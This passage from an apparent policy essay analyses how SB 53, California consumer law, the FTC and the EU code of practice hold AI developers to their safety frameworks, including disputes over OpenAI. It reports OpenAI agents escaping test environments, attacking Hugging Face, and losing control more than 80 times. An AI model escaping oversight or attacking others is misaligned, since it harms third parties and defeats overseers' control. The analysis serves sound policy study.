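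A developer may also change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The act does not define "material" or require a list of changes, so a general explanation of a long revision might be enough. It also does not require advance notice. A developer could loosen a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and publish the new text on 30 March, and the act does not specify which version would apply to that release. Still, a company that quietly replaced its framework, as Meta did in March 2025, would now risk a penalty.

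A company that breaks its framework, misses a required publication or report, or makes a banned statement can be made to pay up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For the smallest company the act covers, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a campaign group, customer or rival that spots a breach can report it but cannot take the company to court under the act.

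The act protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The act does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who told METR about a skipped test would have to rely on other laws for protection, even though evaluators may be best able to understand the problem.

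### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, the non-profit that logs edits to companies' safety documents, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI had broken the act at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the new legal requirement. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would place the model in one of three tiers for each risk, and the tier would determine the safeguards. OpenAI did not publish tiers for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, for GPT-5.6 itself in July or for GPT-6 Astra in September.

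OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to severe risks. Under that framework, it had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the framework's highest level. OpenAI said the newer framework explains how existing practices align with particular legal requirements. The Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's own agents had just made prominent.

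The accusation could mean that OpenAI never assigned the tiers, in which case it may have failed to follow its framework, or that it assigned them privately and may have failed to publish a summary of the results. OpenAI's best answer is probably that its older ratings serve the same purpose as the tiers. That is easier to argue for cyberattacks, where it published a rating, than for loss of control. OpenAI has also described the newer framework as an explanation, but this is a weaker defence because SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes.

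The possible penalty is small. It would be at most $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or at most $12 million if each missing tier does. No court has decided how to count violations under the act.

The possible breach was easy to find because anyone could compare the framework with the reports on the three models. Before 2026, the same comparison would have shown only that OpenAI had not done what it said it would.

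### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already looking at OpenAI over a separate matter, the July attack on Hugging Face. He announced an investigation into the attack in September, and on 30 September his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. The California Department of Justice said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that the subpoena concerned cybersecurity incidents and that the department was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law.

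On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. The complaint could still include an argument based on SB 53, because California courts can treat a breach of another law as an unfair business practice.

The state is using OpenAI's safety assurances as evidence against it. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Consumer law can cover safety assurances like these wherever they appear, including in a blog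 post or an advertisement.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) described the case.

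The investigation has already revealed more than OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The higher figure is OpenAI's own count, and many of the incidents may have harmed nobody.

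SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of them. The act counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, or amounts to a catastrophe. Deception by a model can also count, but only if it undermines the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face might not have met any of these conditions. Even if OpenAI reported it, the public would not know, because the reports are confidential and the state will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027.

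The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents against both OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count far more violations when a company misleads many people. In a case over pelvic mesh implants, courts counted individual marketing communications and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $302 million. Bonta also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's testing and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Those orders could cost the company more than the penalties.

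### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company made a claim or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable customer and that matters to the customer's choice. A false statement about safety testing could qualify if it influenced a hospital's decision about which AI model to buy.

On 30 September 2026 a senior FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, for unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In mid-October the agency subpoenaed both companies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing Axios's unnamed source, says the FTC asked for marketing materials, content about privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards. The agency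 also planned to seek testimony from top executives. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

The FTC has published little else. When it confirmed the investigation, it had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary from the law firm Baker Botts a month later, described no charges. It reported that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had promised to enforce existing law strictly but had also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

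Even when the FTC wins a case, it generally cannot impose a civil penalty for a company's first deceptive claim. It obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. The agency can also cancel an order, as it did with Rytr's.

Consumer law may discourage some revisions too. In 2004 the FTC took action against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses for children, for applying a looser privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one. An AI developer might face similar action for loosening a safety promise on a model that customers had already bought. The analogy is uncertain, because Gateway's customers had handed over personal data relying on the old policy, whereas few people read a safety framework before choosing a chatbot.

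### The EU code of practice

Under the EU's AI Act, a company's promise is a way of meeting duties the law already imposes. According to Help Net Security, every provider of a general-purpose model must produce technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, whether or not it signs a voluntary commitment. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate risks, report incidents and protect their models from attack.

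The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these broad duties. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the most advanced models.

The safety chapter resembles SB 53 but is more demanding. Signatories write a framework, give the AI Office an unredacted copy and send it a report on each model before release. They normally have independent evaluators test the model. Each framework update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why. That would address the unannounced changes Zhu found, but mainly for the regulator, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where these help to deal with the risks.

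The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta is still bound by every duty in the act, and can show that it meets them by, for example, comparing its own measures with those in the code. The Commission has warned that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information. xAI is in the same position on transparency and copyright, the chapters it declined. Its partial signature resembles selective honouring, except that the duties behind those chapters still apply.

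To fine a signatory that ignores the code, the Commission has to show that the company broke the act. The Commission does take the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine. The code therefore supports a promise indirectly, by giving the regulator a detailed description of compliance.

| Legal basis | Who chooses the wording | Who can enforce it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
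| SB 53 | The company | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| EU code and AI Act | Independent experts; companies decide whether to sign | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Federal consumer law | The company | FTC | Usually none until the company breaks an order |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The company | Attorney general and local prosecutors; people who lost money can sue, but not for penalties | $2,500 per violation, plus repayment and court orders |

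### Will companies promise less?

A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones. If one developer promises outside tests before every release and misses a test, while a competitor promises to "consider" outside tests and never arranges any, only the first has broken SB 53, even though it was more careful. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said of developers in Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

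OpenAI's case shows how easily a company could avoid being held to its promises. The act lets developers use several tiers of risk but does not require them. OpenAI could replace its tiers with a general description of its thresholds, publish a justification within 30 days, and so avoid the same accusation next time.

The evidence is mixed on whether such laws lead companies to promise less. Microsoft switched to reviewing its framework yearly, the minimum SB 53 requires, so the law may have led it to weaken a more ambitious promise. But the framework OpenAI wrote for the law covers loss of control, which its older voluntary framework did not. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also loosened some commitments before Newsom signed the act, so they were already promising less without legal pressure.

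The objection is strongest against SB 53 and consumer law, under which a company that promises less has less to break. It is weaker against EU law, where a vague framework may not satisfy the underlying duty. SB 53 does at least stop a large developer from abandoning its framework altogether, which it could do when its only promise was the one it made at Seoul. Whether that makes up for vaguer promises depends on how much the specific ones were worth. A precise commitment that a company could drop without explanation may have protected the public less than a looser one it has to follow.

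### Will regulators act?

These laws also depend on public authorities that may lack staff or will. Only the California attorney general's office can seek penalties under SB 53, and it also enforces much of the state's other law. After the legislature passed SB 53, Attorney General Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The plan suggests that the office did not yet have the expertise it wanted. Eight of its lawyers besides Bonta appear on the complaint against OpenAI, which leaves the office less time for other companies.

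Bonta has not yet obtained all the information he wanted through his legal powers. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says that it has cooperated. A court can order a company to hand over more, but that takes time, and the models under dispute may be out of date by then.

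California sued OpenAI even though the state depends heavily on the AI industry, so economic dependence doesn't reliably prevent enforcement. AI-related companies there attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). One explanation for the suit is that Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so Bonta doesn't answer to the officials who write the budget. The attack had also drawn worldwide attention, which made inaction politically risky. A missing risk tier attracts far less attention, and Bonta's known actions since September have concerned the hacking incidents.

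Companies and the federal government may also challenge the laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Bonta's office says it has opposed three federal attempts to block state regulation of AI. xAI has sued to stop another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without suing. Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that companies could raise xAI's arguments against future transparency laws.

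Weak regulators are a reason not to rely on these laws alone, but they don't make voluntary promises preferable. Checking those promises requires the same scarce evidence, and nobody has the power to demand it. Without an investigation, the public would still know of only 27 incidents at OpenAI. The greater danger is that customers and legislators treat a framework as proven because the law requires it, when an understaffed authority such as the EU's AI Office may not have checked it.

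### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois has created a duty to undergo an annual audit, which a company cannot avoid by editing its own framework. California's SB 53 only requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors. If it writes that it will use them when it judges this useful, as OpenAI did in its April 2025 framework, it can go years without using one and still comply.

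Annual audits would also partly address the worry about regulators. Bonta's office opened its formal investigation of OpenAI after a highly public attack. An auditor would check the company every year, whether or not anything had gone wrong, and could find a neglected safeguard before it failed. The state would need fewer specialists of its own if it could rely on the auditor's report.

If auditors check only whether a developer followed its own rules, as under the White House accord, developers again have an incentive to promise less. Letting auditors also judge whether the safeguards are adequate would avoid that problem, but they would need standards that the industry and its critics have not yet agreed on.

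Who chooses and pays the auditor matters just as much. Gujarat's audits were also annual, but they were unreliable while the plants did both.
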